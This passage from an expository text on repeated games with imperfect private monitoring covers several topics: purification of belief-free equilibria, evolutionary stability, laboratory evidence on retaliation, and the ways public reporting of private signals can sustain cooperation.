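This defence fails for the two-state strategy because Ann's tastes do not depend on her signals. Suppose her gain from defecting today is 1 + x, where x is a small private amount that changes every period. Bob's strategy makes her later loss exactly 1. She therefore defects when x is positive and cooperates when it is negative, whether her last signal was good or bad. Wolitzky raises the same objection, asking why an otherwise indifferent player should base her choice on irrelevant past information rather than on small shocks to taste.

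Matsushima's objection assumed that players ignore irrelevant information. In *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, Barton (2026) proves that players with slightly private preferences must do so. They act on information only if it affects their own payoffs or helps them predict what others will do.

Barton's opening example is a seller who knows which product would suit a buyer but cares only about profit. Product A earns her 3 and product B earns her 5. The buyer follows her advice only if she publicly burns an amount of money equal to her profit on the product she recommends. She ends up with 0 either way, so she is willing to give honest advice. But if the true profits are 3.1 and 5.05, and the buyer does not know this, the seller keeps 0.1 by recommending A and 0.05 by recommending B, so she recommends A to everybody and her advice is worthless.

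The proof works as follows for Ann.

1. Fix the way the others will respond. Each of Ann's actions then leads to definite expected consequences, so she chooses from a fixed list of options.
2. Her payoff from each option is a straight-line function of her tastes. In the example above, defecting instead of cooperating is worth x.
3. Her payoff from the best option is the highest of these lines at each point. This makes it a convex function, and here it is 0 for negative x and x for positive x.
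4. If two different options are equally good, the function has a kink at that point, because the slope changes from one line to the other. Here the kink is at x = 0.
5. A convex function is smooth almost everywhere. If Ann's tastes follow a continuous distribution, they fall on a kink with probability zero, so she almost always has a single best option.
6. Her signal changes neither her payoffs nor the others' responses, so the best option is the same after every signal.

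The conclusion depends on x having a continuous distribution. If Ann's x were exactly 0 with probability 99 per cent, she would usually be indifferent, and the two-state strategy could survive with small adjustments.

In a belief-free equilibrium, Ann's plan after a good signal and her plan after a bad one are both best replies to Bob's plan, whatever he has seen. We can therefore hold Bob's history fixed and apply the proof, however closely the signals are correlated. Since almost every type of Ann has a single best action, she takes it after both signals. Bob ignores his signals for the same reason, so both play the equilibrium of the one-period game. Barton's result also covers constructions in blocks, but only for the first period of each block. Hörner and Olszewski's players use that period to announce whether they are being generous or harsh. In a prisoner's dilemma they would now always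 open with D, so they could not use their opening action to announce this.

Barton also shows that, with conditionally independent private signals, any actions that players choose with certainty in some period must form an equilibrium of the one-period game, so Ann and Bob cannot plan to cooperate with certainty in any period. If there is also a public signal, players whose actions do not depend on their private tastes can respond only to that signal.

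*Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) studies perfect monitoring, with independent payoff shocks for each player in each period. For almost all distributions of the shocks, if players remember only the last period, no equilibrium of the game with shocks comes close to the version of Ely and Välimäki's strategies with the same memory. However, according to an earlier abstract under the same title by Bhaskar (2007), players with infinite memory can approximate any equilibrium in which every action always has positive probability.

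Barton explains that under perfect monitoring, cooperation can survive private tastes, but the players' behaviour depends heavily on exactly how those tastes vary. Under private monitoring, the belief-free property itself disappears. Nearby strategies may still produce similar play, but the players would then have to care about each other's beliefs.

### A population that drifts towards defection

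Heller changes the opponents instead of the payoffs. Imagine a large population whose members meet in pairs to play the whole repeated game, and in which more successful strategies spread. Everyone uses the two-state strategy and starts in the Good state, until a few people begin to defect in every period. At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a two-state player | Against a constant defector |
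|---|---|---|
| **Two-state player** | 0.944 | −0.472 |
| **Constant defector** | 0.944 | 0 |

Since the two-state strategy makes its opponents indifferent, defectors lose nothing against it. Against another defector, they earn more than a two-state player would, because the two-state player sometimes cooperates. If 1 per cent of the population defects, defectors earn about 0.005 more on average than two-state players, and the advantage grows as they spread. Once everybody defects, a player who cooperates does strictly worse, so nothing drives the population back to the two-state strategy.

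A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and does strictly better against every other best reply than that reply does against itself. Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it just repeats an equilibrium of the one-period game. For almost all payoffs, belief-free equilibria also fail a weaker test, under which newcomers may do equally well but not better. In the hawk-dove game, for example, newcomers who meet can use the actions and signals of an early period to coordinate roughly, so they take opposite roles more often later and raise their joint payoff.

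Some sensible equilibria fail even the milder test, including the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. Heller therefore proposes a very weak requirement, which an equilibrium fails only if a chain of successful invasions leads from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. Cooperative belief-free equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma still fail, as do review strategies that are belief-free at the start of each phase.

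Sekiguchi's kind of equilibrium also fails in Bhaskar and Obara's version. Each player starts by randomising between grim trigger and permanent defection, so permanent defection is a best reply to the mixture. It is also the only best reply to itself, so defectors can take over in one step.

Heller's result doesn't cover how likely the first defectors are to appear, and it assumes that people copy whatever earns more. But it applies even if everyone knows all the payoffs and discount factors exactly. Heller also cites a 2013 result of Sugaya and Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes to the monitoring. Together the two results suggest that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that survives both kinds of change. Heller makes an exception for highly correlated signals, with which some cooperative equilibria are stable.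 Whether a new mechanism could make cooperation stable when signals are independent is left open.

### Ways to restore the incentive to punish

Barton treats belief-free constructions as idealised versions of equilibria in which players have a real reason to respond to their signals. One possible reason is that the signals are slightly correlated. Suppose Bob makes p a little higher than 0.139 and q a little lower. Ann then prefers to cooperate if she is confident that he is in the Good state and to defect if she is confident that he is in the Bad one. If errors are independent, this gives her no reason to respond to her signal after the first period, because the signal carries no information about his state. But if 90 per cent of errors coincide, a bad first signal lowers the probability that he is still in the Good state from 0.999 to 0.875. This drop can determine her action if it matters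 more to her than her private shocks. Barton warns that such equilibria are hard to construct.

Ann's payoff might also depend on the signal, for example because she enjoys retaliating after a bad one. If she always enjoyed it, she would always retaliate, but in equilibrium she does so only 13.9 per cent of the time. Her resentment would have to outweigh her other motives in exactly that share of cases.

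One could also accept strategies that are only approximately optimal. If Ann's δ is 0.91 and she follows a strategy designed for 0.9, she gives up about 0.05 of one period's payoff each time she defects. Many people would not notice such a small loss. Barton finds this less satisfying because Ann's errors would have to depend on her signals, and such errors are better described as a bias towards retaliation.

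The belief-based approach avoids irrelevant information altogether. In Sekiguchi's construction with δ = 0.55, Ann is indifferent only before period 1. After that, if she has followed her strategy so far, departing from it lowers her average payoff by at least 0.07, so small shocks do not change what she does. Private tastes can also replace the initial randomisation. According to Heller, Bhaskar and colleagues observed that these equilibria are simple to purify.

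Even differences in patience can produce the mixture that Sekiguchi's equilibrium requires. Suppose that 85.5 per cent of players have a δ slightly above 0.55 and the rest have one slightly below, and that each player knows only his own. The more patient players strictly prefer to start with grim trigger and the others strictly prefer to defect, which gives exactly that mixture. A bad first signal is then evidence that the other player is impatient. The strategy is still not a Blackwell equilibrium, which would require the same plan to be optimal for both groups.

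Barton sketches how private shocks in every period would affect such equilibria. People would contribute less to a common project in periods when their cost of contributing is high, so a bad signal would always be some evidence of a real shortfall. The noisier the signals, the more common shortfalls must be for a bad signal to be convincing, and people will fall short more often only if punishments are milder. The two-state strategy implies the opposite, since p rises from 0.116 at ε = 0.01 to 0.185 at ε = 0.10. Barton's argument is informal, but experiments can test whether people retaliate more or less when their signals get noisier.

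### Retaliation in the laboratory

Olszewski's simplified version of the two-state strategy is a form of generous tit-for-tat, in which a player responds only to his last signal and is more likely to cooperate after a good one. In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (2019, journal version 2020), Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama measured how strongly people retaliate. They recruited 224 students at the University of Tokyo, who each played five repeated prisoner's dilemmas with randomly chosen partners. Each game continued after every round with probability 29/30. The signals were right 90 per cent of the time for half of the students and 70 per cent of the time for the other half.

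Mutual cooperation paid 60 points each and mutual defection 15. A lone defector got 70 and his partner 5. Cooperating therefore cost a player 10 points and gave the other 55. If w is the difference between a partner's probabilities of cooperating after a good and after a bad signal, and r is the probability that a signal is right, a player is indifferent when

10 = (29/30) × (2r − 1) × w × 55.

This gives w = 0.235 for the accurate signals and 0.47 for the inaccurate ones. The students behaved differently.

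| | Signals right 90% of the time | Signals right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Observed w | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Required w | 0.235 | 0.470 |
| Expected return next round on the 10 points | 15.5 | 6.1 |

The last row applies the formula to the observed w. With accurate signals, students punished more than equilibrium requires, so cooperating was clearly worthwhile. With inaccurate signals they punished too little, so a selfish player would have done better by defecting. Averaging over individuals instead of over choices lowers w to 0.297 and 0.247, but the pattern is the same. Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) had also found in *Behavioral Approach to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that people retaliate more severely when monitoring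 is more accurate.

Kayaba and colleagues then estimated which strategies the students used by finding the mix, from a long list of strategies, that best explains their choices. Between 60 and 80 per cent followed some form of generous tit-for-tat. Many people therefore use the kind of strategy that belief-free theory describes, but not with the probabilities that would make their partners indifferent.

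*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared how much players cooperated under three kinds of monitoring, once they had gained experience. At New York University, 206 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.9 and the same expected payoffs in all three treatments. In the first, players saw each other's actions. In the second, both players saw both signals of those actions, and in the third, each saw only the signal about the other player. The signals were right 90 per cent of the time.

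| | Perfect monitoring | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

Private signals led to about as much cooperation as perfect monitoring, although in theory cooperating with them requires much more complex strategies. The belief-free equilibrium predicts a stronger response with noisy signals (w = 0.37) than with perfect monitoring (w = 0.29), but the players responded more strongly under perfect monitoring.

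The two experiments led to different explanations of why people forgive bad signals. In the journal version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that strategies under noisy monitoring are more complex and more lenient. A lenient player does not start to punish after a single bad signal. Kayaba and colleagues argue that their students responded to each bad signal with some probability rather than waiting for more. They point out that earlier studies had mostly considered strategies without randomisation.

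Cooperation is harder for people who keep changing partners. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Duffy and Ochs rematched players at random within groups of 6 or 14. The players could not sustain cooperation, even where contagious punishment could in theory have supported it.

Aoyagi and colleagues also report that Matsushima and Toyama attribute the greater retaliation under accurate signals to psychological costs that people bear when they cooperate or defect. If those costs depend on what a player has just seen, his signals affect his own payoff, and Barton's theorem does not apply to him. He may punish even when it lowers his earnings, as the Tokyo students with accurate signals did. But this motive does not guarantee enough punishment, since the students with inaccurate signals punished too little to deter a selfish partner.

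## Reporting private signals in public

In the equilibria described so far, players punish each other based on signals that only they observed. These equilibria require players to be either unsure what the other is doing or exactly indifferent between actions. If the players can talk, they can instead announce their signals at the end of each period and let future play depend only on the announcements. Nobody can check what another player saw, but everyone hears the same reports and so knows whether a punishment has begun. Aoyagi (2005) credits Matsushima, Compte and Kandori with the first models of this kind, in which all players report publicly and at the same time. Because the signals are noisy, even an honest report may be wrong, so announcements can't identify a deviator with the certainty possible on a network with accurate observation.

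### The cost of an honest report

Suppose Ann and Bob play the standard prisoner's dilemma with independent signals that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and agree that any bad report ends cooperation for ever. As under grim trigger, Ann knows that a bad first signal is a mistake. If she reports it honestly, she gets a payoff of 0 from then on. If she reports a good signal instead, cooperation continues with probability 0.9. So she hides every bad signal, and Bob can defect without consequences.

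Rewarding Ann for bad reports would not help, because she would then report a bad signal in every period. The players also cannot check her report against Bob's, because independent signals carry no information about each other. Ann is willing to report honestly after every signal only if she expects the same future payoff whatever she reports.

Bob's future payoff still has to depend on Ann's report. By the same calculation as for the two-state strategy, a bad report must lower it by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so mistaken reports lower each player's average payoff by 0.125 per period. Ann cannot receive what Bob loses, because she would then have a reason to accuse him. Each player therefore averages 0.875, which patient players can get from the two-state strategy without communicating. The inefficiency arises because players need incentives to reveal their signals, which are unreliable. Compte (1998)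 identifies this source of inefficiency in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*.

### Paying a bystander

When there are at least three players, Matsushima and Kandori avoid the loss by transferring payoff from the offender to a bystander. Another player makes the report that triggers the transfer.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information*, apply this theorem to firms that agree to share information about security breaches. Disclosure hurts the firm that discloses but helps the others, and each firm privately judges whether the others have been open. A version of their game for Ann, Bob and Carol keeps the familiar payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and gives each of the other two 1, so each player gets 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 2. Each player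 receives a separate signal about each of the others. Every signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the rest.

After each period all three report their signals. Each bad report triggers one payment.

| Bad report | Who pays | Who receives |
|---|---|---|
| Carol about Ann | Ann | Bob |
| Carol about Bob | Bob | Ann |
| Bob about Ann | Ann | Carol |
| Bob about Carol | Carol | Ann |
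| Ann about Bob | Bob | Carol |
| Ann about Carol | Carol | Bob |

Suppose each payment is worth 0.75 in today's payoff. If Ann defects, she gains 1, but the chance of a bad report from each of her two observers rises by 0.8. Her expected payments rise by 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.2, so she cooperates. Any payment above 0.625 would be enough.

Her reports appear only in the last two rows, where she neither pays nor receives anything, so she has no reason to lie, whatever she has seen or done. When all three cooperate, each pays and receives an average of 0.15 per period, so mistaken reports cost the group nothing.

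The game has no money, so Ann transfers payoff to Bob by having the players move to a future in which her average payoff is lower and his is higher by the same amount, for instance because he may sometimes defect while she cooperates. At δ = 0.99, a transfer of 0.75 changes each average payoff by only about 0.008. If all three players were already getting 1, they could not make such transfers, because any defection lowers the total. They therefore aim for slightly less than 1, and can come closer to it the more patient they are.

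The reports play the part of a public signal, so Ann does not need beliefs about what Bob saw when she chooses her action.

Matsushima and Kandori need three conditions on the signals, which Naghizadeh and Liu explain:

1. When the players are holding someone to the minmax payoff, a deviation by any punisher must either change what the others see or fail to benefit him.
2. For any two players, the signals of the remaining players must reveal, statistically, that one of the two has deviated.
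3. Those signals must also distinguish a deviation by one of the two from a deviation by the other.

The third condition would fail if Carol saw only one signal about the joint output of Ann and Bob. If a bad signal made Ann pay Bob, he would gain by defecting and causing bad signals. If a bad signal reduced both their payoffs, mistakes would again lower the total payoff. When the conditions hold and the players' payoffs can vary independently, every feasible payoff above the minmax level is a sequential equilibrium payoff for players who are patient enough.

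### Waiting before reporting

With two players there is no bystander, so Compte delays the reports, which lets the players use a better test. Suppose Ann and Bob report only at the end of a block of T periods, and Ann's report hurts Bob only if all T of her signals were bad.

Suppose T = 3 and signals are wrong 10 per cent of the time. If Bob always cooperates, all three signals are bad with probability 0.001. If he defects once, the probability is 0.009. The punishment must therefore reduce his payoff by 1/0.008 = 125 times what he gains by defecting once. If he cooperates, he expects to be punished only once in a thousand blocks, so his average loss is 0.125 times that gain per block. With reports in every period, he lost that much each period. Further defections within the block raise the probability by larger amounts, to 0.081 for two and 0.729 for three, so the first is the most tempting.

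| Periods in a block | Chance that a cooperator is punished | Size of the punishment | Loss per period | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 12.5 | 0.063 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 125 | 0.042 | 0.958 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 12,500 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

These figures ignore discounting within a block. The players must be very patient, because the worst future Bob can face must be bad enough to provide the required punishment. With blocks of three periods, δ must be above about 0.992, and with blocks of five, above about 0.9999.

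Ann must keep her signals to herself until the block ends. If she announced a good signal after the first period, Bob would know that he could no longer be punished and would defect for the rest of the block. She is willing to report honestly at the end because the players again keep her own future payoff the same whatever she reports.

Compte shows that two players can almost always approximate an efficient outcome if they delay reporting their signals. With three or more players, he proves a folk theorem for payoffs that give every player more than an equilibrium of the one-period game does.

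### When a player's own signals give the result away

Correlated signals undermine Compte's test, as they do long reviews, because a player can guess how the other is judging him. Suppose each signal is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and when one player's signal is wrong, the other's is also wrong with probability 0.9. If Bob cooperates in the first period of a two-period block and sees a good signal, the chance that Ann's signal was bad is only about 0.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the signals were independent. He therefore risks little by defecting in the second period.

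To deter him, the punishment would have to be about 9.5 times as large. It would then lower his payoff by an average of 0.26 per period, compared with 0.028 if the signals were independent and 0.056 if the players reported every period. Even a slight correlation eventually causes this problem, because the players need ever longer blocks to approach full efficiency.

Obara's *Folk Theorem with Communication* (2005, published in 2009) solves the problem by letting Bob's own report affect whether he is punished. At the end of the block, the players use the reports for each period and a public random draw to decide whether Bob gets a mark for that period. They punish him only if he gets a mark for every period. They choose the rule for marks so that, if Bob cooperates and reports honestly, he thinks a mark equally likely whatever he has seen.

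In one of Obara's examples, Ann and Bob each take a private reading of a hidden outcome, and cooperating makes a player's reading more accurate. Suppose the outcome is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects, and that a cooperator's reading is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a defector's 20 per cent. Bob gets no mark if his report agrees with Ann's. He gets a mark if he reports good and she reports bad, and gets one with probability 0.121 if he reports bad and she reports good.

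| What Bob did and saw | Chance that Ann saw bad | Chance of a mark if he reports good | Chance of a mark if he reports bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Cooperated, bad | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.011 |
| Defected, good | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.096 |
| Defected, bad | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.025 |

If Bob cooperates and tells the truth, the chance of a mark is 1.1 per cent after either reading. He therefore cannot learn from his readings whether he will be punished, and he cannot safely start to defect at any point in the block. If he defects, the chance is at least 2.5 per cent whatever he reports, and about 6 per cent on average if he reports as well as he can. Lying after cooperating also raises the chance. As in Compte's scheme, the average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

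This works because Bob's signal predicts Ann's better when he cooperates than when he defects. Obara requires such a relationship for only one player. The players can deter Ann with transfers to Bob, which don't reduce their total payoff, as long as Bob's punishment also outweighs anything he could gain by manipulating those transfers. The theorem covers payoffs above those of an equilibrium of the one-period game, which in the standard prisoner's dilemma means all payoffs above the minmax level. It holds for almost all signal distributions if, for every player, the others have at least as many possible signals as he has actions, and if, for at least one player, the others have at least as many possible signals as he has combinations of action and signal. For example, if Bob is that player and has two actions and two signals, Ann needs at least four signals.

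### Making honesty strictly better

In the three-player scheme, Ann reports honestly only because she gains nothing by lying. If she had a slight private wish to protect Bob, she would hide every bad signal about him. The belief-free equilibria are fragile in the same way, but here the fragility affects only what Ann says, not whether she cooperates.

In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, McLean, Obara and Postlewaite prove a folk theorem under a stronger condition. After every public history, any player who changes his action, or changes his reports in a way that affects anyone's future payoff, must lose at least a fixed amount η, measured in today's payoff. Their test uses the reports of all players together, including those of the player they are judging, while Matsushima and Kandori use only the signals of the players outside each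 pair.

Their theorem also requires every player to have a strict best reply, better than his other actions by at least η, both when he gets the highest payoff the game can give him and when the others hold him to his minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement for any η up to 1, because a player defects in both situations and would lose 1 by cooperating.

McLean and colleagues write that their conditions on signals hold whenever the other players' signals are rich enough to identify every deviation in action. That cannot be right if the signals are independent, because the conditions also require some correlation. In the three-player example, the signals are rich enough, but Ann learns nothing from hers about what Bob and Carol saw. Her expected gain from any given report is therefore the same whatever she has seen, so she cannot strictly prefer one report after a good signal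 and another after a bad one.

Suppose that when Ann misreads Carol, Bob also misreads Carol with probability 0.9. Carol pays Ann an extra 0.25 whenever Ann's report about her agrees with Bob's. After a bad signal, Ann expects 0.225 from an honest report and 0.025 from a false one. Carol cannot influence how often the two reports agree, so her incentives do not change. If the players do the same for every report, each pays as much as he receives on average. A plan to hide all bad signals about Carol now lowers Ann's expected payoff by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per period, and defecting lowers it by 0.2. A private taste smaller than 0.02, or a small enough mistake about δ, no longer changes what she does or says.

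In average payoff terms, the margin is only (1 − δ)η, which is 0.0002 for η = 0.02 and δ = 0.99. McLean and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can do better in the limit. If the required loss shrinks more slowly than 1 − δ, no equilibrium meets the requirement once players are patient enough. This is because the threat would have to come from a substantial drop in future payoffs at every history, including those where payoffs are already as low as possible.

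### Whether the players need to talk

These theorems show that talk is enough for cooperation, but Matsushima and Kandori acknowledged that they had not shown it to be necessary. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) gives an example in which it is necessary. Ann and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each of them 2, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator −1. Each then privately sees one of two signals, called red and blue here.

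| | Both cooperate | At least one defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both see red | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Both see blue | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| They see different colours | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Suppose two colleagues each investigate the same question. If both work hard, they usually reach the same answer. If one shirks, their answers agree only by chance.

Bob sees red half the time and blue half the time, whatever Ann does. Without talk, her action doesn't affect how he is likely to behave later, so she defects in every period however patient she is. The only equilibrium payoff is 0.

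If the players can talk, they report their colours after each period and cooperate as long as their reports have always matched. After a mismatch, both defect for ever. Ann reports honestly after cooperating because a false report would cause a mismatch with probability 0.98, compared with 0.02 for an honest one. If she defects, the reports differ half the time whatever she says. At δ = 0.8, each player gets 1.85 by following this plan, and Ann would get 1.34 by defecting. The punishment is credible, as under perfect monitoring, because both players know when it starts.

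For talk to help, the correlation has to be higher when the players cooperate. Awaya and Krishna also reverse the example, so that the colours usually match only if both players defect. Ann can then defect and report a colour at random, which produces exactly the pattern of reports that cooperation would. Talk then doesn't help, and the only equilibrium payoff is again 0.

### A limit on payoffs without talk

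To show that the first example is not a special case, Awaya and Krishna derive a limit on what players can achieve in silence. Let d be the most that one player's deviation can change the probabilities of what the others see, and M the largest payoff in the game, ignoring signs. Suppose Ann plays the same action in every period, regardless of her agreement with Bob. After t periods, she has changed the probabilities of his possible private histories by at most td. Adding up the consequences with discounting, his reaction can lower her payoff by at most

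2dMδ²/(1 − δ).

If a player would gain more than this amount by switching to a fixed action when nobody reacts, the agreement cannot be an equilibrium. The remaining payoffs are those of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is a joint plan for everyone's actions, possibly random, from which no player would gain more than the stated amount by committing in advance to a single action.

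In the dilemma above, players who do not communicate can get a symmetric payoff of at most 12dδ²/(1 − δ). Awaya and Krishna apply this limit to a version with three signals, in which d is 0.02 and the players' signals match 98 per cent of the time if both cooperate. At δ = 0.8, the limit is 0.768 each, while players who report their signals can get 1.887. The probability of continuing to cooperate depends on how far apart the reports are, so a small discrepancy is less likely to end cooperation than a large one. Requiring an exact match would give 1.85.

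Poor monitoring does not always prevent cooperation without communication. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors from the same paper, two players get 10 each if they choose the same action, and otherwise one gets 11 and the other 0. If they match, both receive the same random signal, which determines what they play next. If they do not match, their signals are unrelated. Neither player's action affects the probability of each signal the other sees. Yet for δ of at least 3/11 they can match in every period and get 10, compared with 7 in the one-period equilibrium, because a player who deviates can no longer predict his opponent's next action.

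*On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) studies firms that can secretly cut prices, as in Stigler's work. It gives conditions under which firms that talk can collude almost perfectly at a fixed discount factor, while firms that do not talk remain well short of this. The firms' sales are strongly correlated when their prices are equal and less correlated when one firm undercuts the other. A firm that has cut its price therefore cannot easily guess which sales figure to report so that it looks consistent with its rival's.

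These results are consistent with Sugaya's folk theorem, in which players do not need to communicate. Sugaya fixes the signals and lets the players become more patient, whereas Awaya and Krishna fix δ and vary the signals. Their limit on payoffs rises with δ. When d = 0.02, it passes 2, the payoff from constant cooperation, at a δ of about 0.90, and above that δ it rules out nothing. In the two-colour example, d is exactly 0 and greater patience does not help. Sugaya's theorem excludes such signals because it requires each player's signals to carry some information about what the other did.
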